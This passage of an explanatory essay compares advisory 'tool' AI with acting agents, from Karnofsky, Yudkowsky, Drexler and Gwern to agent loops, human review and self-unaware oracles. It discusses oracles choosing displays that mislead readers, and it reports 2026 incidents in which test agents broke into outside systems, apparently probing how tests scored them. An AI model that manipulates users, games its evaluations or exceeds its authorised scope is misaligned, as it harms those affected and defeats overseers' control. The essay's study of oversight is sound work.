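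Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. He saw no reason for such a program to trick the driver, since it gains nothing if the driver follows its advice.

Karnofsky thought that writers on oracles were describing either an agent with its own aims that people keep in a box, or an agent carefully designed to have the aim of answering helpfully. That second aim might be as hard to get right as any other safe aim. A tool in his sense, by contrast, has no aims. It may misread a request and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary mistake. His distinction is about what selects the output, since a boxed oracle and a tool could print the same plan.

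Karnofsky had already discussed the idea by email with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought the Singularity Institute's work was important (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky sent him a sketch of the program, which goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each, scores that outcome against what the user asked for, and reports the action with the highest score. In Karnofsky's view, only the prediction step had to exceed what people and computers could do at the time.

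Critics had told him that a tool would need to act to collect data. He answered that it could treat D as fixed and, if more data would help, display a proposal for collecting it. A hospital's tool might recommend testing forty stored blood samples, and a person would decide whether to order the tests. Once some kinds of proposal had proved reliable, people could let the program skip the review for those kinds. He also thought a tool could help improve its own code, as long as the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool.

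### Finding the plan

Yudkowsky replied later that year that leaving out the last step didn't make the rest of the problem easy. He didn't deny that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, or that it might turn out to be the right design.

No program can go through every possible action. A plan with 20 steps and 100 options at each step has 10⁴⁰ versions, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner has to use shortcuts, so the plan it returns depends on which plans the shortcuts make easy to find, as well as on P. Good shortcuts can be hard to invent. According to Yudkowsky, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that outdid people at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs, so its internal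 workings would look much like those of an agent built for the same work.

Suppose the treatment request is for a cancer and P is how much the tumour shrinks. A compound that kills every fast-dividing cell would score very well, but it would also destroy the patient's bone marrow, which makes blood cells. If a thousand of a million candidate compounds work this way, a random pick has a 0.1% chance of being one of them. But the hundred with the highest scores might all be of this kind, because killing fast-dividing cells also shrinks the tumour. This can happen without the program having any intention to deceive. An agent running the same search would find the same compounds, but with the tool, a doctor sees the plan before the patient takes anything.

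### What the doctor would have to see

A person may not be able to judge a plan by looking at it. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue chose a move, the full explanation was a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky imagined a planner that proposes a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer. If biologists couldn't work out for themselves how the protein would fold, they would have to take the plan on trust.

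To notice the danger to the bone marrow, the doctor would need to see the patient's predicted blood counts over the following weeks. A program that scores only tumours doesn't have to predict them, so its designers would have to make it predict effects outside the score and then decide which ones to display. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins. If the tool reported what the compound does to each of those proteins, a doctor who spent a minute on each entry would need more than eight working weeks to read the report.

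So the program has to select which effects to report, and Yudkowsky argued that this is a hard problem in its own right. A person who asks what a plan will do wants to hear about the effects they care about. In his example, a plan frees up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. A program that has no information about the value of music might not list the loss of the music as an effect.

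Simple rules for choosing what to show the doctor would often leave out important effects. A list of the twenty largest changes could omit a small disturbance of the heart's rhythm that kills some patients. A list of the effects doctors usually ask about would include bone marrow damage, because cancer specialists already look for it, but would miss a harm that no known drug causes. Showing whatever is most likely to change the doctor's decision would be better, but that requires a model of what the doctor values. Muehlhauser thought the need for such a model was much of the reason an advisor would be so hard to build.

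Designers could also reward the program for displays that work well, but this creates new dangers. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast of an early death come true. Yudkowsky argued that the obvious repairs fail in other ways. A program rewarded for good outcomes may make a false statement if it leads people to the outcome the program counts as good. One rewarded for the user's happiness may persuade the user to take drugs.

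These failures occur only if the program chooses its display for the effect on the reader. A comment on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* points out that the prediction step in Karnofsky's sketch is ambiguous about this. It could estimate what would happen if people carried out a plan, or what would happen if the program displayed it. Suppose that treatment A cures 80% of patients who receive it, but looks so strange that only 30% of doctors would use it. Treatment B cures 60%, and 90% of doctors would use it. If patients recover only when they are treated, the first estimate favors A and the second favors B.

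| Treatment | Cured if doctors use it | Cured if the program recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 24% |
| B | 60% | 54% |

A program that uses the second estimate recommends B. It could also raise A's score by making A look more familiar than it is. A program that uses the first estimate recommends A and can't gain from a misleading description, because the calculation already assumes that doctors will use the treatment. In principle, designers can therefore avoid Yudkowsky's worst cases. But developers train chat systems partly on users' ratings of their answers, which rewards displays for their effect on the reader.

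Karnofsky answered that software engineers had dealt with the display problem many times. A driver couldn't make sense of the numbers inside Google Maps but can easily understand the route map. Yudkowsky countered with the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could easily tell why it recommended a particular film. The route map also works partly because drivers know something about roads and a bad route delays them by only a few minutes. A doctor considering an unfamiliar compound lacks comparable knowledge, and a mistake could seriously harm a patient.

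### Whether tools are the normal kind of software

Karnofsky had also argued that people should expect advanced AI to arrive as a tool, because nearly all software is a tool or can run as one. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the programs they interact with and overlook the rest. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Designers often leave out a step for human approval because it isn't worth the delay.

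The treatment request involves some decisions that people have time to make and others that come too fast for them. Doctors can and should take a week to choose between compounds, but they can't approve each heartbeat if the treatment includes a pacemaker.

Someone could build an agent on top of a tool as easily as on LawZero's predictor. Tallinn raised this objection to tools in 2011. His example was a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends the data. Karnofsky agreed that the conversion was probably easy, and that the tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about a program like Tallinn's. He wrote that Google Maps would drive a car only if someone connected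 the two, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but several companies have since spent billions of dollars on cars that plan a route and drive it.

### Many bounded services

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both discussing a single very capable system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that many narrower systems could do the same work, an arrangement he called comprehensive AI services. Each service has a limited task, such as translating a text or checking a design, and one of the tasks is to develop new services. AI research could then speed up without any system rewriting itself. *Book Review*, Scott Alexander's review of the report, summarises the idea as a future in which AI looks much as it does now, but better.

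A system can have very broad knowledge and still do only one thing with it. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, but each job ends once it has turned one text into another. Developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency would also select against any other activity, because that would waste computing power.

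Drexler applies this to medicine. Nate Soares, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, had warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody has to give the whole task to one system. The hospital could use one service to suggest which proteins to target, another to design compounds, and a third to look for harmful effects. Doctors, regulators and patients would still make the decisions they make now.

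This arrangement helps the doctor more than a single tool would, because a service trained only to find faults is more likely to report the bone marrow damage than the program that designed the compound. Drexler also suggests training models on news, law, fiction and advice columns to predict what people would disapprove of, so that people can focus their limited attention on the effects most likely to matter to them. The report argues that advice can be very good without being designed to win acceptance, as in the treatment example, where the program scores each treatment assuming doctors use it. It concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal for bad reasons.

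The main objection is that services can combine into an agent. If a program gets a plan from one service and a prediction of the results from another, has a third carry out the next step, and repeats this until it reaches a goal, the whole arrangement plans and acts, like Tallinn's master program with more parts. Drexler answers, correctly, that a group of systems with separate tasks doesn't have to behave like one system with one goal. Whether it does depends largely on how people score it. Suppose the hospital rewards its whole set of services for the number of tumours they shrink, and keeps the versions that do best together. A lax safety checker raises that number by letting more compounds through, so the hospital would select for laxness without anyone intending it. The argument that efficiency rules out other activities works only while developers score each service on its own task.

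Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding such agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study. He also accepts that a world with comprehensive services could easily build superintelligent agents, since building them would be one more service, but he hopes that people would by then have equally capable advice and security services to protect them. These are arguments about how AI development might go, and the report includes no experiment testing whether a large collection of services would stay bounded.

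### Scoring the prediction

In 2023, eleven years after the original exchange, participants in an online discussion debated who had been right. The person who started the discussion credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, which can discuss almost any subject and do nothing until someone types a question. But the writer Gwern Branwen had argued that systems limited to advice would lose out to agents, and the same person thought Branwen was winning in the end, because developers were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

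Other participants thought the record counted against an older fear, that a capable system would take instructions too literally. In a well-known illustration, a machine ordered to fill a cauldron floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full. GPT-4 generally understood that kind of request as a person would. Yudkowsky had listed four parts of Karnofsky's tool that nobody could explain how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting the world, finding a plan and explaining it to the user. By 2023 developers had made a lot of progress on the first. But one participant warned that a model trained on human writing could also learn deception from it without anyone asking for that.

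The discussion assessed only the forecast about which kind of system people would build. It couldn't settle whether tools are safer, because nobody had built a superintelligence of either kind. The forecast looks worse now than it did then. According to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, AI companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

Language models have also weakened an assumption behind Karnofsky's two steps. He thought, without much confidence, that an intelligent system must list possible actions and score them before it acts, so a programmer could always print the list instead of carrying out the top-scoring action. A language model contains no such list. It writes a plan one piece of text at a time, and if someone asks for its reasons, it writes more text, which may not describe how it arrived at the plan. Developers can still control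 the output, for example by holding each command until a person approves it. Many programs for writing software work this way and let the user switch off the approvals with one setting, whereas Karnofsky had expected people to relax their reviews gradually, after checking that each kind of action was reliable.

### The policy case for tools

If a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent, keeping AI systems as tools may take laws as well as good design. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes such laws. The essay defines artificial general intelligence by its autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that systems with all three at or above the level of the most capable people should stay off limits for now. It uses "Tool AI" for all other AI that people can control.

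Aguirre's definition differs from Karnofsky's. Karnofsky would call a program that bids in auctions without supervision an agent because it acts, while Aguirre would call it a tool because it can do very little else. A superhuman general advisor that only displays plans would be a tool under both definitions, though Aguirre warns that any system with two of the three properties is riskier and needs much more careful management.

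The essay recommends hard limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI systems, which would in effect prohibit superintelligence. It also recommends making developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove fault. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it is sufficiently safe and controllable. A company deciding whether to sell an advisor or an agent would then have a financial reason to choose the advisor.

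Aguirre argues that people would give up surprisingly little. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Biologists and doctors could make rapid progress with tools like this. People could still decide to build more powerful systems later, but they might not be able to undo a disaster. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer and that this is a real drawback. The harm would fall mostly on patients who die in the meantime. The case for waiting is still strong if the danger is as great as Aguirre believes, but it depends on nearly everyone waiting.

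According to the essay, people should be closely involved in what a system does and make the important decisions themselves, not just click "approve". Where a system does act alone, its developers should state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that figure, as engineers do for aircraft. If a doctor approves a compound without being able to judge it, the system would still fit Karnofsky's definition of a tool, but it would hardly meet the essay's standard for human involvement.

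Aguirre's answer to whether people could manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". A passive system can still help someone make a weapon, so he would regulate an expert system for virology strictly even if it were narrow and never acted. Limits on computing power will become harder to enforce as chips get cheaper, and less relevant if better algorithms need less computation. Aguirre also acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training such systems to be poor at planning, or designing oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Such an oracle might explain how a cancer grows, but it would not give a hospital a treatment plan.

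## Systems that plan and act without a person in between

Few developers design their systems to avoid questions about what to do, and many now let a language model carry out its own suggestions. They can do this without changing the model, by passing each answer to software that executes it and sends the result back to the model as the next question.

Programmers call this arrangement an agent, although they took years to agree on what the word meant. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, who had collected 211 definitions on Twitter, settled on defining an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". By tools he means things such as a search engine or a program that edits files, not the planning systems that Karnofsky meant.

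### From an answer to an action

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual loop in a few lines of code:

1. The program gives the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and names an action.
3. The program executes the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The program checks whether the goal has been met and, if not, returns to the first step.

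The program also stops when it has used up its budget or reached a set number of steps, which is 50 by default. If three steps bring no progress, it hands the task to a person. Robots can run on the same loop. In the design that *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes, the model may give only one command per turn, because the results of physical actions are hard to predict. A reply with no command ends the task.

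*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) defines such a system formally as a set of states S, a prompt function p and a harness h. In state s, the program sends the prompt p(s) to the model M, which samples a completion c from the distribution M(p(s)). The harness output h(s, c) is then either the next state or a signal to stop. M is not part of the definition, so a developer can put the same model into many different loops. If h always stops after one completion, the system is an ordinary question-answerer. The definition treats everything outside the model as deterministic, which is more accurate for software than for how patients respond to treatment.

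A system that answers questions through a text box may also plan and act in a loop before it responds. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle agentic if it either pursues a goal on its own, by breaking it into smaller questions and revising its plan, or has access to an environment such as files, databases or the web. The user gets a response in every case, and can't tell from the response alone whether the system changed anything while producing it.

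### How the loop supplies a goal

Suppose a hospital has a program that only forecasts blood sugar. A nurse enters a patient's current reading and a dose of insulin, and the program predicts the reading an hour later. Its developers trained it on old records to forecast accurately. The hospital then adds a loop that runs the program for every possible dose, gives the patient the dose whose forecast is closest to 100, and repeats this each hour.

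If the reading is 220 and each unit of insulin lowers it by 40, the loop gives three units. If the patient eats a meal and the reading falls only to 180, the loop gives two more. The combined system steers the reading towards 100 and corrects for disturbances, though nothing in the forecaster sets 100 as the target. If someone mistyped the target as 20, the forecasts would be just as accurate, but the loop would give five units at the start, which could kill the patient.

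Here the goal is a number that anyone can read and change, much as Bengio wants for his planned agent. In agents built on language models, the goal is usually less clear because it is a sentence that the model has to interpret. Developers also train models on whole runs of a loop and reward the sequences of actions that complete a task. This training selects the model's outputs for their effects. The model itself can then become goal-seeking, and disconnecting the loop would not restore the original predictor. Genewein and colleagues note that, in theory, adding explicit planning to a good enough predictor produces a general agent. They consider it an open question how far today's loops supply that planning and how far reward-trained models have learned to do it internally.

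A loop can also build up a tendency that nobody chose. *The Coming Loop*, a programmer's essay, criticizes language models for writing code to handle errors that can't occur. One such addition does little harm, but if every pass through the loop adds another, the program becomes harder to understand while looking more robust. The essay also reports that loops work astonishingly well for some jobs, such as translating a program into another programming language. The new program can be checked against the old one, since both should do the same thing.

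### Genies, sovereigns and previews

Bostrom's genies and sovereigns were hypothetical in 2014. Quillette (2024) classified ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, as an oracle. It classified as genies the versions that customers could link to actions, which OpenAI released a year after ChatGPT's launch.

A genie stops after carrying out each command, while a sovereign keeps working towards an open-ended aim. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to build safely. People can give it tasks that take limited effort, and it needs only enough power to complete them. The genie can ask questions before and during the work. Its designers would have to explain what it means to cure a cancer without killing the patient, which is hard but probably easier than describing everything people value.

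Bostrom wrote that a genie would ideally follow the intention behind a command rather than its exact words. A genie that took "end this patient's pain" literally might give a fatal dose of a sedative. As a further safeguard, he considered having a genie preview the likely results of a command and wait for confirmation. Reading notes on Bostrom's book, published as *From Superinelligence* (sic), add that people could divide a large change into stages and review each one, and that a genie could refuse commands that it predicts will end in disaster.

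These safeguards all depend on how well the genie understands the person giving the command. Grace argues in *Superintelligence 15* that a preview helps only when the genie knows that some feature of the outcome might bother the person but isn't sure that it would. This is because the genie, like a tool displaying a plan, has to choose what to mention. If it is wrong about the person's values and has no sign of the error, it will leave out the important detail.

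Bostrom agreed that a genie looks more dangerous than an oracle. He thought that anyone who plans to confine a genie tightly might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints. In an early mailing-list message, he had also suggested that it might be easier to persuade people to ask an oracle a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a safe world-changing AI.

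He nevertheless doubted that oracles are safer overall. An oracle gives enormous power to whoever controls it and offers little protection if that person is malicious or foolish. A genie has the same weakness. A sovereign doesn't depend on one person's commands once it is running, and it could include precautions against foolish use, but its builders would have to get it right the first time.

An oracle is most similar to a genie that shows a preview. In both cases, the system produces a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. A hospital using an oracle has to think to ask about the plan's consequences, whereas the genie would describe them unprompted. The oracle still has the advantage that people carry out the plan slowly and may notice problems along the way. A genie that worked in stages could keep some of that advantage.

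### The price of waiting for approval

Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to advice would lose to agents, because customers would pay more for agents and because agents would become more intelligent.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the remaining steps come to take up most of the time. Suppose a doctor needs an hour to review each plan that a program draws up:

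| Time to plan | Time to review | Total | Speed-up from removing the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 2 times |
| 6 minutes | 60 minutes | 66 minutes | 11 times |
| 36 seconds | 60 minutes | 60.6 minutes | 101 times |

The doctor works equally fast in all three rows. But as the program improves, the review takes up a larger share of the total time, so a hospital that competes on speed has more reason to drop it.

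People may also stop improving the system's decisions. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which players may consult a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

In another of Gwern's examples, YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called this the largest single launch improvement at YouTube in two years, and explained that the new system could lead users "toward a different state". The improvement came from steering users, so customers may be paying for behaviour that the designers of safe oracles are trying to prevent.

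A participant in *Superintelligence 16*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on tools, doubted that people would be much of a bottleneck, because people do some things quickly and the first very capable systems would be scarce and expensive. The point about expense has since weakened. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023.

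### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern's argument about intelligence begins with a short proof that the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer and so can do whatever a tool does. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof compares only performance, and an agent that performs better may still be more dangerous.

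A system can learn faster if it chooses what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find which of 1,000 doses is the lowest that damages cells. Testing doses at random would take hundreds of tests, while always testing the middle of the remaining range would take ten. For some simple problems, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

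A fixed set of data sometimes contains almost nothing to learn from. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grips, so a robot learning to grip has to act on its best guess, see what happens and try again. AlphaGo first learned by predicting people's moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Records of expert behaviour also lack the mistakes experts avoid, so a Go program trained only on human games could respond badly to a strategy too poor for any human player to try. A passive system may therefore be unsafe because it is incompetent in unusual situations.

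Most of these examples don't require freedom to act in the world, though. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer. Gwern counts attention as a kind of action. Attention is how a neural network selects which parts of its input to concentrate on, and a model that only answers questions can use it too. In the dose example, the program could display each proposed test and wait for a person to approve it, as Karnofsky suggested, though this would add ten delays. Gwern makes a strong case that systems should choose their own computations and data. The case for letting them act unsupervised is weaker, except where learning takes a very large number of real trials, as it does for the robot arm.

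### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Agents have improved quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR lowered some recent values by up to 20% in March, and in May it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% success rate is far too low for unsupervised work. If a job consists of ten such tasks and their results are independent, the agent completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

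Developers have adopted much of what Gwern recommended, and they train their leading models with rewards as well as on text. Genewein and colleagues think that data from systems acting in simulations and in the world may make up for a shortage of good human writing. But they see clear weaknesses in today's models, for example in planning reliably and in continuing to learn after training.

Gwern's economic argument implies that companies will replace people with agents wherever waiting is costly. But the companies may gain less than the agents' speed suggests, because faster coding doesn't speed up deciding what to build, testing it or finding users. Genewein and colleagues suggest that tasks that still require people could become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too. Removing people from those tasks would save time but make the result worse if their work was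 necessary.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later investigated and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. These agents were working on cybersecurity tests, so the incidents don't show how often an agent doing office work would exceed its instructions.

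Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered training, evaluation and use with tools. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

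The pauses mostly affected reward training and tool use, the two steps that turn a predictor into an agent. They also show that companies sometimes accept delays that, according to Gwern's argument, they would avoid. But competition continued, and on 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted initial access. *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, an October article in Business Today, describes the model's intended work. On 29 September, six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no law makes a company wait for its rivals.

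### What a person in the loop adds

A person can stop an action that the system's own checks would allow. In the standard loop, the program requests help when the agent is stuck. An agent making rapid progress by unauthorised means will not trigger that rule, so developers need a separate check before each action.

Reading everything afterwards is not a practical substitute. The agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would have taken a supervisor over 190 hours to read at ten seconds each. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out.

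Approving every action can be slow, and people tend to check less as they come to trust a system. Gwern notes that they also easily accept fluent answers that are wrong. Grace points out that checking in once a day causes little delay, while having to understand every internal decision could make a system extremely slow. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review lasts two minutes, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours. If only 20 are hard to undo, reviewing just those takes 40 minutes. This avoids most of the delay, provided that someone can identify those 20 in advance and the other 980 don't add up to something harmful.

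A commenter on Arbital's article warned that the burden could grow exponentially. A person making a long-term decision may need advice from AI systems, and those systems may in turn need people to make decisions for them. If each decision required three others, there would be 81 decisions at the fourth level down. The commenter proposed an agent that consults a person on a small random share of occasions and otherwise predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction.

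Such an agent would avoid most of the waiting. Another participant objected that a powerful search for plans could find one that would kill the person but that they would approve by mistake. The prediction of approval would be correct, so asking the real person every time would not prevent this unless the review also brought in information that the plan had left out.

How much the delay from human review matters depends on how long the rest of the work takes. If making and testing a compound takes thirty days, an hour of review lengthens the process by about 0.14%. The delay also matters very little when a doctor reviews a hospital's choice of treatment. In automated trading or defence against computer attacks, the same hour could make the system useless. Developers have the strongest reason to remove the reviewer from these fast tasks, where a person would also have the least time to notice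 that an agent had exceeded its authority.

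## Systems with and without a model of themselves

Instead of having a person review an agent's actions, designers could limit a system by building it without a model of itself. A system can't plan to steer events through its outputs unless it represents the fact that its outputs affect them, so an oracle without a self-model should be unable to form such a plan. Researchers disagree about whether a very capable predictor could avoid developing a model of itself. Others have worked out how completely a system could model itself.

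### Third-person and first-person models

Suppose three oracles forecast whether a bank will fail. The first has learned only from banks' accounts and has no self-model. The second has also read the newspapers. It has a third-person model of itself, because it represents a famous forecasting system whose announcements frighten depositors. But it doesn't represent its own next output as one of those announcements. The third has a first-person model, which links its outputs to their effects.

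In the earlier bank example, announcing either a 40% or a 95% chance of failure would make that figure accurate. The second oracle has to predict what the famous system will announce, as it would predict any other news. If it assigns a 90% chance to an announcement of 40% and a 10% chance to an announcement of 95%, it calculates the chance of failure as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 45.5%. That is a sensible forecast for someone waiting for the announcement. But when the oracle prints it, 45.5% becomes the announcement, and depositors react to that number rather than to 40% or 95%.

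The third oracle can work out that both 40% and 95% are self-consistent. If it selects answers for low expected loss, it can also work out that 95% scores better. So a first-person model can improve the forecast and also makes deliberate steering possible, but whether the oracle has a reason to steer depends on how it selects its answers.

### An oracle with no concept of "me"

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Steven Byrnes, 2019) proposed building an oracle that never gets a first-person model. Byrnes called a system self-unaware if its model of the world gives no special status to the system, its parts or its consequences. The oracle could learn by predicting hidden pieces of a large body of data, such as the internet, from the pieces around them.

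Such a system doesn't represent itself as having inputs or outputs, so people couldn't simply ask it for help. A simple, separate program would search the system's model of the world. To find a cancer treatment, the program would look for the most probable course of events in which somebody discovers a cure within ten years. The result might describe a university scientist who combines a certain immune therapy with a certain blood therapy. People would then try the combination themselves.

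Byrnes argued that a system like this would have no motive to manipulate its readers, copy itself or avoid being switched off, because it would not know that it is a computation running in the world. It could still learn any public fact about itself. If newspapers reported that an oracle on a supercomputer in Mexico had found a cure for cancer, the system would add that oracle to its model of the world, and might read the oracle's code. But Byrnes held that no amount of third-person information would give it a first-person view. He compared this to David Hume's point that no one can work out what they ought to do from facts alone.

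The news would change the system's answers, though. If people next asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the most probable scenario might be that the scientists in Mexico consult their oracle again. The system would then have to predict its own answer. It couldn't do this by simulating itself exactly, since the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. It would need an approximate model, which might be wrong. If the model wrongly represented the oracle in Mexico as manipulative, the system would predict a manipulative answer and print it, even though it had no aim of its own.

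Byrnes thought this would be a bizarrely specific mistake. It seems less bizarre for a system trained on the internet, which contains many stories about scheming computers. As a precaution, he suggested asking for a scenario in which a group with no access to any AI oracle finds the cure. Like a counterfactual oracle, the system would then describe a world without its answers. That world will be harder to predict from recent evidence if most laboratories come to depend on AI.

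Byrnes also noticed that a scenario could leave out something important, such as the fact that a successful cancer treatment also starts a plague that kills everyone. He suggested checking that the scenario isn't extremely improbable and asking follow-up questions about the treatment's effects on lifespan, cells and the environment. The answers might be wrong, but the system wouldn't have chosen them to mislead. That is an advantage over a system trained to win users' approval, although people would still have to think of the right follow-up questions.

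### Whether a good predictor would discover itself

The main objection came from a reader who agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but wrote that "we have no idea how to do this". Anything that affects the world can predict it better by taking its own influence into account. Byrnes had given two examples of self-unaware systems, a future descendant of the language model GPT-2 and an algorithm resembling the human neocortex. The reader thought both could easily come to represent themselves, and pointed out that the neocortex-like algorithm sounded like a description of people.

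Byrnes's other example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. He first claimed that a machine using this method would never arrive at the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff Induction". The reader replied that the example was a special case. The method's hypotheses are all ordinary programs, and no ordinary program can carry out Solomonoff induction, so none of them can be an exact copy of the method. One might still be an approximate copy. Byrnes then published a correction, saying that the predictive program the method selects might have a model of itself even if the method doesn't. He wrote that the answer was "not so obvious".

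The correction applies to neural networks too. Developers can't conclude that a trained network has no concept of "me" just because they understand the training procedure and it contains no such concept.

Byrnes suggested treating this as a problem of secure software design. A system can learn that its outputs have effects only if it has a record of those outputs, such as "I wrote 0 into this register", and evidence of what happened afterwards. Designers could label some variables as self-knowledge and others as knowledge of the world, then prove that the program never mixes them. They would also have to look for leaks, such as a timing fault that carries information about the physical computer into the model.

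Another reader considered removing the evidence instead, by deleting from the system's data everything it had influenced. The reader doubted that this would be enough because of a past job at an advertising company, which removed personal details from its customer data. The remaining data met the legal standard, but the company could still narrow any customer down to three people on average.

Byrnes's approach avoids the need to clean the data, but it doesn't fit current language models well. A language model's output becomes part of its input as it writes, and no label in the surrounding code can stop the model from inferring who wrote that text. An agent loop also adds the results of each action to the input, which gives the system the rest of what it needs to model itself. Byrnes accepted that his design was incompatible with reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train their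 leading models.

A system without a self-model could also behave as if it were protecting itself. One reader gave the example of evolution, which has no concept of itself but has produced organisms that survive and spread. Byrnes replied that a self-unaware oracle would neither keep whatever happened to work, as evolution does, nor foresee the results of its actions, as a dangerous AI would. But people could select among versions of the oracle. If a company kept the versions that customers were most reluctant to give up, it would favour answers that make people dependent, even if no version represented its customers' dependence on it.

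### The dualist Predict-O-Matic

The argument continued in October 2019, after Demski published his story about the Predict-O-Matic. A forum participant offered a $100 prize for clear accounts of how a predictor that knew about itself could become dangerous. Participants discussed a "dualist" predictor, which treats its own computation as separate from the world it predicts, much as some philosophers treat the mind as separate from the body.

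The participant thought predictors might be dualist by default, because machine learning programs had already overtaken people at some tasks and none had spontaneously begun to examine its own workings. Byrnes disagreed. He thought a system that was good at finding deep patterns and represented itself at all would notice the similarity between its own processing and people's thinking, just as people discovered that apples and planets obey the same law. He expected developers would have to design for self-unawareness deliberately, and thought a way to guarantee it at any level of ability would be a giant step forward.

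The participant then asked why discovering this similarity would be a problem, and suspected that the danger came from agency. Byrnes replied that he considered self-unaware systems comparatively safe, but didn't think self-aware ones were automatically dangerous. The two positions are compatible, because deliberate steering requires both a first-person model and outputs selected for their effects. The observation about existing programs is less accurate now, since developers train chat models to state their own names and makers.

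### A program that does the opposite

If a capable predictor can't avoid modelling itself, it may have to answer questions about its own answers. Some of these have no correct fixed answer. Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program's own output will be 1, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. Either answer will be wrong, and more computing power doesn't help, because the program's output depends on the answer.

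The same thing can happen between two players. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that have read each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, each simulation starts another simulation and neither program ever makes a choice. If both could predict perfectly, the player that wins on a mismatch would always switch to avoid a match, and the other would then switch to restore it.

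Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, showed that an oracle can handle such cases if it may sometimes answer at random. Their oracle is a mathematical object, not a proposed product. It receives a program M and a probability p, and answers 1 or 0 to the question of whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M can flip coins and can consult the same oracle. For programs that always finish and output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

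- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
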